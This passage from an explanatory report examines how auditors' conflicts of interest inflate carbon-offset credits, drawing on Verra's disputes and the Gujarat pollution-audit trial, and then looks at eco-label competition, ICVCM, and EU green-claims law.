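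### Lost business and unconscious bias

If a developer claims 1 million credits and the auditor finds only 100,000 justified, roughly what the rainforest studies would suggest, the developer loses $8.1 million at $9 a credit. The developer can hire a different firm next time, and other developers can avoid the strict one. Giles said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that rejecting most of a project's credits would probably be fatal to an auditing company. Auditors compete for developers' business and know what developers want, so developers don't need to threaten them.

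Credit ratings provide some evidence that this kind of pressure matters. Some rating agencies charge the companies they rate, while others charge investors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

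The unconscious bias, known as self-serving bias, is a tendency to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of oneself or one's client. It can affect honest people, even when no money changes hands. Giles and Coglianese describe experiments in which researchers merely told auditors to imagine representing the seller in an invented transaction, and the auditors' judgments shifted towards the seller. In another experiment, researchers made financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small board, hoping this would make them more careful, but it made the bias worse.

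These experiments used made-up or financial cases, so they can't show how large the bias is among carbon auditors. They do suggest that a guaranteed long contract wouldn't be enough to remove it. The contract would protect a strict auditor's income, but the auditor would still be working for the developer. Asking auditors to justify their conclusions at greater length could even make the bias worse.

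### Why offset audits leave room for bias

Checking a carbon project takes much more interpretation than reading a meter. The auditor has to decide whether a forecast is reasonable and whether a company's required rate of return is credible. Under VM0009, the auditor also has to decide whether a reference area is similar enough to the project, although the rules don't define similarity. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. Even an auditor working through a checklist often has to judge whether something is "appropriate" or "reliable".

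Small concessions by an auditor can add up. Suppose the number of credits is the product of ten estimates, and the auditor accepts each one at 5% above the best available figure. None of the ten would look unreasonable, but the project would receive 63% too many credits. Honest mistakes would partly cancel out, since some would be too high and others too low. Although many judgments in real audits are yes-or-no questions, an auditor who resolves most doubts in the client's favour will still approve too many credits.

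Some of the evidence that auditors accept is thin. A reporter for Drilled reviewed paperwork from Indian projects certified by major standard-setters. One developer claimed to have distributed 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs, but the file listed only about 20 interviews with users and gave only the state where each user lived. In a cookstove project, the developer had not yet handed out the stoves and submitted user agreements from an earlier project instead.

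Who pays the auditor is only part of the problem. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told Drilled that an auditor only has to check whether a project meets the standard-setter's requirements, not give an independent opinion on whether the developer's claims make sense. If the rules didn't require the users' addresses, even a strict auditor could have approved the light bulbs.

### The audits of 95 over-credited projects

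Giles and Coglianese wanted to know whether a few careless auditing firms had caused the failures. In a longer report accompanying their editorial, they selected 95 Verra projects that Verra itself or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously over-credited, and looked up who had audited them. The projects protected forests, changed how farmers grew rice or distributed cookstoves.

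The 95 projects had passed 305 audits, an average of more than three each. Of Verra's 33 approved auditors, 21 (64%) had carried out at least one of these audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) specifies that this percentage refers to firms still active in December 2024. Four firms had approved Kariba, for instance, and Giles said all four were still auditing.

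This is good evidence that the failures extended beyond a few firms. If three or four auditors had approved all 95 projects, Verra could have solved much of the problem by removing those auditors.

The sample cannot show how common over-crediting is, because Giles and Coglianese included only projects with that problem. The 64% figure is not a failure rate either, although Mongabay at first reported that two-thirds of the auditors who worked on the projects had missed the flaws, and later corrected this. A large firm is likely to appear in such a sample even if it rarely makes mistakes. If a firm audits 200 projects and has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them would be on a complete list of bad projects.

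The sample is also limited because it includes only auditors chosen and paid by developers. The results are consistent with this payment leading to lenient audits, but also with auditors correctly applying poor rules.

### Verra's own incentive

Verra's staff review every audit before issuing credits, and could in principle catch what a lenient auditor lets through. But Giles and Coglianese point out that Verra's levy rises with the number of credits claimed. At the current rate of 23 cents per credit, the 15.2 million excess credits at Kariba would have brought Verra about $3.5 million.

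Verra loses none of the levy when it reduces a particular claim, but a reputation for strictness could cost it money. Developers who expect a strict review can take their next project to another standard-setter, and Verra then loses all the fees from that project. Giles doubts that any registry wants to become known as the tough one.

A standard-setter that cares about its income over the next decade also has a reason to protect its reputation, because scandals drive buyers away. The global offset market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to $500 million in 2024, according to the Kleinman Center podcast. But the extra fees from a generous decision arrive at once, while the damage from a scandal comes years later and falls on competitors too. Buyers do little to counter this, since many of them also gain from plentiful, cheap credits.

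### What Verra and the auditors replied

Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked 95 of 2,485 projects knowing that they were over-credited, and had accepted the findings of other studies and news articles without checking them. By Verra's own initial count, less than 4% of its validated projects had validations with identified problems, and four firms were responsible for most of those validations.

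Both counts of auditors can be right, since 21 firms may have taken part while four did most of the work. Whether those four were unusually careless depends on their share of all Verra audits, because firms that do most of the auditing will also make most of the mistakes. Neither the 4% nor the 64% is a failure rate. Independent researchers have tested only some of the other projects, and many of those also had too many credits.

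Verra also argued that the three groups of projects had failed for different reasons. The cookstove developer, C-Quest Capital, had accused its former chief executive of misconduct, and federal authorities had brought criminal charges. Some auditors of the rice projects had performed badly, and Verra had suspended four of them over 37 projects. The forest projects had used outdated rules, which VM0048 was replacing. Verra added that it had introduced scorecards for auditors in 2024 and that low scorers had to improve or risk suspension.

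Giles and Coglianese answered in two statements, which REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints. They had said from the start that the sample was not representative. They also argued that the reason for each failure was irrelevant, because auditors had approved the credits in every case. They added that Verra had not denied the conflict of interest.

But the reasons matter for choosing a remedy. Paying auditors differently would not have corrected a forecast that VM0009 allowed, and might not have exposed a fraud based on convincing documents. Verra's new rules may also reduce bias more than Giles and Coglianese concede. Under VM0048, developers no longer choose a reference area, so auditors don't have to decide whether it is suitable. Taking such decisions away from developers gives auditors fewer chances to be lenient, though California's averages show that it is not enough if the official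 figure is wrong.

Verra replied that the party seeking certification typically pays for the audit in other industries too, and asked, "Who else would?" It considers oversight of auditors more important than the source of their fees. Verra also said that projects differ too much for a standard audit price, so the parties have to negotiate one.

Carbon Pulse's *Auditor group rebuts study alleging systemic bias in carbon offset verifications* (2025) reported on 1 August that the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents the auditors, had separately rejected the study's claims. According to REDD-Monitor, the association accused Giles and Coglianese of selective sampling and of misunderstanding what auditors do. The association said that auditors check whether a project follows the rules, while the integrity of the credits "remains the responsibility of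 the program operator", meaning a standard-setter such as Verra.

This is a fair description of an auditor's contract. Giles and Coglianese replied that Verra and others have told buyers something quite different, namely that auditors ensure a project's climate impact is real. They also noted that the association acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and said the practical difficulties of dealing with it were unresolved.

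### The trial in Gujarat

The carbon market offers little chance to test whether who pays an auditor affects the audit, because almost all auditors are paid by those they audit. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme's safeguards required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports.

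Nobody involved thought the system worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues designed a trial with the board that covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The trial ran through the audit years 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

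1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

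Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants under the old system. The researchers neither warned the auditors nor gave the results to the board. They could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems:

| | Plant hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
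| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had apparently made up many of the readings, choosing figures that would not attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though some auditors still slightly understated their readings.

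In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This difference can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

#### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution was not statistically significant.

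The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of these penalties than a plant slightly over the limit.

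The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had two reasons to think the high readings were real: the same plants had records of breaking the limits, and other samples from those plants were also very dirty.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also note that the trial lasted only two years, and that over a longer period the re-checkers might start colluding with the auditors.

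### Which change made the difference?

The trial cannot separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system received all of them. With only 473 plants, the sample was too small to test each change in its own group and get meaningful results. The researchers also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If plants still chose their auditors, paying auditors from a central pool would not stop plants from picking lenient ones. Without re-checks, auditors could accept higher fees and keep inventing figures. Re-checks would have less effect if a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

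When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling during the first year. This suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. The re-checks also seem to have mattered. In the last season, auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate at plants still under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

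The results tell us more about the economic conflict than about self-serving bias, because an auditor who reports pollution without measuring it is making up a reading, not interpreting doubtful evidence in a client's favour. The trial shows that auditors who had been falsifying reports largely stopped when it was no longer profitable. It can't show how much the same changes would help an honest auditor judge a forecast, although auditors may also feel less like the developer's representatives if the developer neither chose nor paid them.

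### Why a counterfactual is harder to re-check

In Gujarat a second team could take another sample from the same outlet pipe ten days later. Pollution varies from day to day, so the two readings would not match exactly, but consistent differences over many visits would expose a dishonest auditor. The bonus was based on this comparison. The researchers subtracted the re-check from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the normal spread of readings. If the auditor reported 140 units, the re-check found 200 and the spread was 100, the score for that pollutant was −0.6.

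A second team can re-measure a forest project's trees and the observed forest loss, but not the loss that would have occurred without the project. If one auditor accepts a baseline of 1,000 hectares of loss and another prefers 400, no further measurement can settle the disagreement.

Random assignment and pooled payment could still work for offsets, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. Re-checks could work for the parts of a claim that someone can measure again, such as carbon per hectare or the number of cookstoves in use. It is much harder to pay auditors for accuracy on the baseline, where most of the excess arises. A standard-setter could compare baselines with later losses in matched forests. But the studies of Verra's projects show that such estimates can be very uncertain for a single project, so an auditor could lose money because of a badly chosen control area.

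Carbon audits are also better than Gujarat's were before the trial. Carbon auditors usually visit the sites, and Verra's staff query their reports, whereas many auditors in Gujarat invented their results. A reform would probably achieve less in the carbon market, where auditors already do much of the work.

### What Gujarat did next

The state adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the study, the board approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, a predetermined fee and re-checks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software introduced that March assigns auditors to plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can influence who audits which plant. The plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed rate. This is one answer to Verra's question about who else would pay, because a company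 can fund its audit without choosing the auditor or bargaining over the fee.

3ie attributes the reform partly to unusual local conditions. A court was already supervising the audits, industry and auditors agreed that the old system had failed, and the board had taken part in the study from the start.

Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random five years later. But the quality of the audits remained uneven. India's national audit office, the CAG, found that in all the cases it examined, auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and the board had not raised these lapses with them. The state government conceded in January 2022 that there was still room for improvement. An auditor with no reason to please a plant may still do careless work if nobody follows up.

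Other Indian authorities have copied parts of the scheme. In Odisha, an order by the state pollution board (OSPCB 2017) exempted one category of industry from routine inspections if its plants submitted yearly audits. The board selects the auditors at random and pays them itself, and it charges the larger plants 25,000 rupees a year.

The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) followed with national rules in August 2025. They require environmental auditors to be assigned at random but leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need a central or pooled fund, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly.

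### Proposals for carbon auditors

Several proposals would bring similar changes to the carbon market. In a 2024 report described by Mongabay, the ratings firm Renoster suggested that Verra draw auditors at random from a pool, pay them from a global fund and give them bonuses for finding excess credits. Auditors in Gujarat instead earned more for matching an independent measurement. A bonus for finding excess credits could encourage auditors to reject sound ones, and there would often be no second measurement to reveal the error.

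Verra declined to assign auditors at random, calling it "complicated" and saying that using auditors from outside a project's region could double the cost of an audit. Verra could choose at random only among firms that work in the region, though in some places that might leave very few. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would also spread the cost of learning about a complicated forest project.

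Transparency International U.S. also recommends choosing auditors at random from a qualified pool. It proposes requiring standard-setters to publish failed verifications and repeated engagements between the same auditor and client, and punishing auditors who repeatedly approve over-credited projects.

Isometric, a smaller registry, already selects and pays the auditors and takes its fees from buyers. Its chief commercial officer, Lukas May, told Drilled that this aligns its interests with those of buyers who want real results. Developers therefore don't choose or pay their auditors, but buyers who mainly want cheap credits could still press the registry to be generous. Giles values the arrangement more as an admission by insiders that the conflict exists than as a solution.

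Gujarat's board had a great advantage over any private standard-setter, because plants could not switch to a rival regulator and risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they failed to submit an audit. Even so, about 30% submitted none in a typical year. If Verra alone began to assign auditors, developers who objected could register with another standard-setter, so the change would work better if all the large ones made it together.

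The market's main bodies have so far preferred to supervise auditors more closely. The UN body in charge of the Paris Agreement's new crediting mechanism, when asked by Drilled about auditors' conflict of interest, pointed to its accreditation process, which relies on auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality. Verra likewise asked the firms that had audited Kariba to re-examine their own work.

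ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) calls for clearer rules on prohibited relationships, fees and repeat engagements. It was written after six months of meetings among auditors, accreditation bodies, standard-setters, developers and others. Some participants thought that contracts between standard-setters and auditors could work better in certain cases. The report notes this view but does not recommend such contracts.

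## Hundreds of eco-labels: competition, confusion and attempts to certify the certifiers

A carbon developer who dislikes one standard-setter's rules can choose among several others. Producers who want an eco-label often have even more options, and their trade association can create a new label if none suits them. Whether this competition helps the environment depends on how much producers' costs differ and whether buyers can tell the labels apart.

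### Counting the labels

Germany's environment ministry introduced the first eco-label, the Blue Angel, in 1978, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *Do "eco-labels" on products prove your sustainability commitment?* (2012). *Choosing the Right Eco-Label for Your Product* (Delmas, Nairn-Birch and Balzarova, 2013) reports about a dozen eco-labels in the 1990s and more than 435 by 2013, in 25 industries. LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018) reported more than 450.

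The 2013 figures come from the Ecolabel Index, an online directory. The growth is real, but a directory compiled later probably misses some early labels that had already disappeared. It also gives a label that hardly anyone uses the same weight as Energy Star, the US government's energy-efficiency label, which has appeared on more than a billion products.

The total is a poor measure of how many labels a shopper has to compare, because a label for paper doesn't compete with one for washing machines. Coffee buyers face at least six labels, and Delmas and colleagues report that consumers have trouble telling them apart.

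*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) breaks down an earlier count of 363 eco-labels by who ran them. Non-governmental organisations ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit firms 42. These categories can mislead, since an industry can set up a non-governmental organisation to run its label.

The European Commission found that almost half of the 230 eco-labels available in the EU had very weak verification or none, according to *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups.

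### Two labels for the same forests

The best-known rivalry is between two forest labels, and Fischer and Lyon (2014) recount its origins in *Competing Environmental Labels*. After governments failed to agree on a global forest convention at the Rio Earth Summit, a coalition including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 to certify well-managed forests. A year later the American Forest and Paper Association, a trade body, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which gave its members more flexibility. In 2005 FSC supporters took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times suggesting that SFI really stood for "Same-old Forest Industry".

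The two schemes differed in who made the rules and who checked compliance. The FSC divides votes among environmental, social and economic members and has relied on outside auditors from the start. SFI companies at first reported their own progress to the trade association. Outside certification became an option in 1998, and in 2007 control passed to a separate non-profit organisation. Companies that want SFI certification now need an accredited outside auditor too.

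SFI's procedures thus moved a long way towards the FSC's. The FSC also made a concession to industry by licensing a "Mix" label for products that combine certified wood with wood that has passed a more basic check. The rules for the forest itself have converged less. SFI limits clear-cuts to an average of 120 acres, while the FSC's American standard sets tighter limits in some regions. The FSC also requires the consent of Indigenous peoples whose rights the logging would affect.

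Competition with the FSC and the campaign against SFI probably contributed to SFI's reforms, but nobody can observe what SFI would have done without a rival. The looser approach attracted more land. Fischer and Lyon cite 143 million hectares for the FSC and 232 million for SFI and the other labels in the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, SFI's international umbrella organisation.

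Such a split is hard to avoid. A label's founders can set strict rules that few companies will meet, or looser rules that most can meet but that achieve little. Whichever they choose, a rival label can try the other.

### Competition between labels that buyers understand

Fischer and Lyon built an economic model of this rivalry. In the model, every company can improve its environmental performance, but some can do so more cheaply than others. Buyers pay more for greener products, though each further improvement adds less to the price. They can't see a company's performance, so only a label lets it charge extra. A company adopts a label with standard *s* if the extra income exceeds the cost:

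**price at standard s − price without a label > cost per unit of improvement × s**

In the model, an activist group sets a single standard for its label to maximise the total improvement across all companies, while an industry group sets a single standard to maximise their total profit. The model assumes that both labels are completely reliable and that buyers understand them perfectly, so any harm from competition comes from the standards themselves.

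In Fischer and Lyon's main numerical example, companies' costs are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 per unit of improvement. The last column below multiplies each label's standard by its share of companies:

| Labels on offer | Activist standard (share of companies) | Industry standard (share of companies) | Total improvement per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activist only | 9.00 (15.6%) | | 140 |
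| Industry only | | 2.16 (43.2%) | 94 |
| Both | 9.00 (8.4%) | 1.53 (42.3%) | 140 |

In this example, when the loose industry label joins the strict activist one, about 7 companies in every 100 switch from the strict label to the loose one, which reduces environmental improvement by 54 units. But 35 companies that had no label now adopt the loose one, which adds 54 units and exactly offsets the loss.

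With other cost patterns they don't. Fischer and Lyon ran many simulations, and in all of them the industry group set a looser standard than it would have chosen alone. Profits and the total number of labelled companies always rose. In some simulations the activist group loosened its standard to win companies back, and the total improvement was always lower than with the activist label alone. In others it tightened its standard, demanding more of the companies that remained, and the total improvement rose in some cases and fell in others.

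Competition between labels tends to help when a few companies can improve cheaply and most cannot, because the second label brings in companies that would never have met the strict standard. It tends to do harm when most companies have similar costs of improving, since both labels compete for the same companies. The effect also depends on how much buyers will pay for each level of improvement. In one simulation, buyers paid most of their premium for the first modest improvement. The activist label attracted 80% of companies when it was alone. With a rival it kept only 20%, even after loosening its standard, and the total improvement fell sharply.

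The order of entry also matters. In this model, an activist label that joins an existing industry label can only help, because the activists would otherwise stay out. The forest labels arrived in the opposite order, where the second label could either help or do harm. Fischer and Lyon suggest that a second label may be useful while an industry is new to green production, and that merging labels may be better once most companies have learned to improve cheaply.

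This is compatible with the view in Trellis' *How to Maximize the Performance of Ecolabels*, a practitioner's reply to Lyon, that stricter labels from non-profit groups don't always have the greatest impact. Researchers can't use the model to settle the question for forests without knowing each company's costs. The model also omits campaigns against the rival label, though the FSC's supporters used them heavily.

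### Labels that buyers cannot tell apart

Harbaugh and colleagues drop the assumption that buyers understand the labels. In their model, a product's quality is fixed, and the company decides whether to pay for a label it qualifies for. Buyers know roughly what range of standards is possible but not how strict a particular label is, so when they see one they have to judge both the product's quality and the label's strictness.

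A buyer who sees a low-emission label on a large sports utility vehicle may conclude that the car is cleaner than it looks, or that the label must be easy to get. Harbaugh and colleagues call the second conclusion the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he would not join a club that accepted people like him. A label therefore does little for a company with a bad reputation, which has the most to gain from proving that its product is good.

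Additional labels make this worse. If buyers can't tell which labels are strict, a label proves only that the product met the easiest of them. Suppose product quality is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and so is each label's standard:

| Labels in the market | Products that qualify for at least one | Expected quality of a labelled product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67 |
| 2 | 67% | 63 |
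| 10 | 91% | 54 |

Without any label, buyers expect a quality of 50. With ten labels in the market, seeing one on a product raises their estimate by only 4 points. If a label costs as much as 10 points of quality are worth, no company will want to be the first to buy one. But if every company that qualifies already has a label, buyers will expect a quality of only 8 from a product without one, so companies will keep paying for labels even though buyers learn almost nothing from them. Both outcomes are stable, and Harbaugh and colleagues show that this holds in general when there are enough labels, unless certification is too expensive for any company to buy.

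Companies that share a label also affect each other's reputations. A company with a bad reputation gains by adopting the same label as respected companies, which then have a reason to leave. Ecover, a Belgian cleaning-products company, reacted in much this way. Delmas and colleagues report that in 2009 it boycotted the EU's official eco-label, complaining that lax rules let in weaker products and damaged its reputation.

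Harbaugh and colleagues intend their model for consumer goods. A company that buys timber or pulp in bulk has good reason to find out what each label requires, so confusion should matter less to it than to a shopper.

### Shopping for a certifier

In a third model, a seller chooses among certifiers of known strictness. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval persuades more buyers. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes this choice for technology standards, but choosing an eco-label is similar.

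Suppose buyers want to be at least 75% sure that a product is good, and the seller knows no more about it than they do. Two certifiers each approve every good product, but the lenient one also approves half of the bad ones and the tough one a tenth. If buyers think a product is 70% likely to be good, approval from the lenient certifier raises the figure to 82%, which is enough. If they start at 40%, lenient approval raises it only to 57%. Tough approval would raise it to 87%, so the seller has to go to the tough certifier and has only a 46% chance of passing.

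Sponsors of attractive products therefore choose friendlier certifiers. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found that better technology standards also tended to come from organisations friendlier to the sponsor. A lenient certifier does not always indicate a poor product, and Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulating the choice of certifier can sometimes do more harm than good.

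This reassuring result depends on buyers being able to tell the tough certifier from the lenient one. If they can't, the seller of the doubtful product will choose the lenient certifier too, and the tough one will lose its customers. Competition can support strict standards when buyers recognise them and will pay for them, but it pushes standards down when buyers treat all labels alike or, like some buyers of carbon credits, prefer the cheapest one that lets them make a claim.

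### What buyers can tell

Many buyers seem to know little about individual labels. The EU's flower label is the most widely recognised in Europe, yet LSE Business Review reports that 40% of people in the United Kingdom said they didn't know what it meant. Recognition can be much higher after years of promotion. Nearly four in five American households recognise Energy Star, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. But the supermarket chain Tesco dropped the Carbon Trust's carbon label in 2012, citing its high cost and minimal recognition among shoppers.

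Recognising a label is also different from knowing how strict it is. Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Matthew Potoski, who wrote the LSE Business Review article, looked for a simpler clue. They compared the rules of 189 of the 352 eco-labels in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations, according to who sponsored them:

| Sponsor | How its rules compared |
|---|---|
| Independent organisations, including environmental groups | Strongest: most often required outside audits and corrective action reports |
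| Governments | In between: more often required environmental assessments and outside audits than industry labels did |
| Industry associations | Weakest: often required companies to collect data, but less often to improve |

This ordering matches Fischer and Lyon's model, in which activists set a stricter standard than industry does, and a government that cares about both profits and the environment would choose one in between. The ordering is useful to a shopper who knows nothing else about a label, but it describes averages and is based on the labels' written rules. A label can require an outside audit and still set an easy standard or fail to act on what the auditor finds.

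Shoppers can also use this clue only if they can see who the sponsor is. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that the FSC and SFI marks look alike, and SFI is now formally a non-profit organisation. Someone comparing two packs of paper would have to know the labels' history to tell which label was created by industry.

Companies are confused too. Researchers at the Swiss business school IMD and the technical university EPFL surveyed more than 1,000 executives, including some at Nestlé and Hewlett-Packard. As ISHN reported, the executives said labels strengthened their brands, met customers' demands and protected their companies against pressure groups, but many doubted the rigour of the criteria and procedures. An executive at the pump maker Grundfos said parts of the market looked like "a new industry of 'selling stickers'". Joana Comas Martí, a supply-chain expert, described a feeling among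 companies that many label providers start with good intentions but end up mainly trying to survive.

These are opinions, and some come from companies that would gain from fewer or cheaper labels. But the executives choose labels as part of their job, so their confusion suggests that even professional buyers can't be relied on to keep standards high.

*Mapping the Eco-Labeling Landscape* (2026), a review of research published since 2000, found little clear evidence that eco-labels change what consumers buy or lead to meaningful environmental results. Its two teams of coders narrowed 854 search results to 52 studies, which they sorted by theme.

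The review is stronger evidence of a gap in the research than of labels failing. It maps what researchers have studied but doesn't combine their estimates of labels' effects. It may also have missed relevant studies, because its searches paired general terms such as "eco-label" with others such as "carbon footprint" or "consumer behaviour". A study of whether FSC certification reduced logging damage could easily have used none of these words.

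### Standards for the standard-setters

Buyers who can't judge hundreds of labels could rely on another organisation to do it for them. The FSC, the Marine Stewardship Council and other label owners founded an alliance called ISEAL in 2002. Its code of good practice requires members to consult the people affected by a standard, review the standard regularly, arrange impartial checks and monitor the results. Harbaugh and colleagues mention ISEAL as an attempt to reduce confusion by making standards more transparent.

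The code can expose a label that lacks proper consultation or checking. It does not rank labels by strictness, because each member sets its own requirements. Two forest labels could both follow the code while allowing clear-cuts of very different sizes, so a buyer would still not know which to choose. The founders also owned labels, so they were writing rules for organisations like themselves. They had reason to protect the reputation of serious labels, but less reason to set requirements that some of them would fail.

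The carbon market's equivalent, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), examines the substance of the rules more closely. Its ten Core Carbon Principles cover matters such as additionality, permanence and independent auditing. The Council first assesses a standard-setter as a whole, then the standard-setter's methodologies for each type of project. Credits can carry the Council's label only if both pass.

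The Council's early decisions largely agreed with the research. In June 2024 it approved methodologies for capturing landfill gas and destroying chemicals that damage the ozone layer. That August it rejected eight renewable energy methodologies because their additionality tests were not strict enough. Developers had earned about 236 million credits under them that were still unused, roughly a third of the market. The standard-setters' own reviews had allowed all of those credits.

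The Council's November 2024 decision to approve three methodologies for protecting forests is harder to defend on the evidence. One of them, VM0048, replaces Verra's older rainforest rules. It gives developers less say over their baselines, but those baselines are still forecasts. Verra had not yet issued any credits under VM0048 when the Council approved it, so nobody had been able to test its rules against results.

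Approving a methodology also doesn't establish that a particular project is good. The developer chooses the auditor, who may still accept doubtful figures, and the Council does not repeat the audit. Credits the Council rejects can still be sold, and companies that want only the right to make a claim have little reason to pay more for credits with its label. The Council can help careful buyers find better credits, but it can't make other buyers choose them.

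### The EU's new law on labels

Governments, unlike a private council, can ban the weakest labels. Until recently, EU law did not define what a label was, an official at France's consumer protection authority told the trade publication CosmeticOBS. Inspectors could act only if a company used a label in a misleading way.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) changed this by allowing companies to display a sustainability label only if a public authority has established it or if it is based on a certification scheme. Member states had to pass national laws by 27 March 2026 and apply them from 27 September, according to Carbon Trust's *Certification Scheme Requirements under Directive (EU) 2024/825*, which covers how the organisation's own labels would comply.

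Under the directive, such a scheme must be open to every company that can meet its requirements, and its owner must consult experts and affected groups when writing them. The owner must also be able to suspend or withdraw the label. A third party independent of both the owner and the company must monitor compliance.

These rules should remove labels that companies award to themselves. In Harbaugh and colleagues' terms, this raises the easiest standard a label might represent, so every remaining label becomes more informative. But the directive doesn't specify how demanding a private label's requirements must be. A label with an easy standard is still legal if the checks are honest, and a company can still pay the firm that checks its compliance, as is usual in certification.

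The directive is stricter about carbon offsets. Companies may no longer call a product climate neutral because they have bought credits. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the claim must be based on the product's actual impact over its life cycle. Volkswagen could not use the Kariba credits to advertise an electric van in the EU today, even if the credits had been sound and properly audited.

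American guidelines already treat vague claims such as "green" and "eco-friendly" as likely to mislead, but the EU now bans them unless the company can prove outstanding environmental performance, for example through the EU's official label.

The directive covers sales to consumers but not dealings between businesses, according to Travalyst's (2024) legal guidance for label owners, so a paper mill may still show a weak label to a printing company. This matters little if professional buyers are as well informed as Harbaugh and colleagues assume, but the executives in the IMD and EPFL survey did not seem well informed.

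#### The law that did not follow

In 2023, the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the Green Claims Directive, to govern how companies prove specific environmental claims. Companies would have needed an accredited verifier's approval before making a claim such as "made with 30% less water". To limit the number of labels, the directive would also have required new private schemes to get official approval and show that they added something to the existing ones.

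Member states wanted a less strict version, and set out their position in June 2024 in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*. According to another Council paper, they wanted to limit the cost to businesses by exempting some claims from prior verification, and to let governments keep creating national and regional labels.

In June 2025, shortly before the planned final round of negotiations, the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, objecting that the rules would burden millions of very small businesses. The talks collapsed. In August 2026, Gros (2026) reported in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that only half of the EU's plan had survived. Companies could no longer make unfounded claims, she wrote, but had no clear way to prove that their claims were true.

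The surviving half also depends on national governments. When the new rules took effect, the European Environmental Bureau complained that too many member states were late in passing their own laws. Where those laws are in force, inspectors can act against a label that lacks independent checks. But anyone can launch a new label without showing that buyers need it.

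## The Marine Stewardship Council and Energy Star: how two labels' checks were tested

Even independent checks of a label, which EU law now requires, may not work. Outsiders have tested the checks behind two of the best-known labels. Environmental groups formally challenged the certification of fisheries under the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) label, and scientists compared certified fish stocks with others. US government investigators applied for Energy Star, the energy-efficiency label, using invented companies and products.

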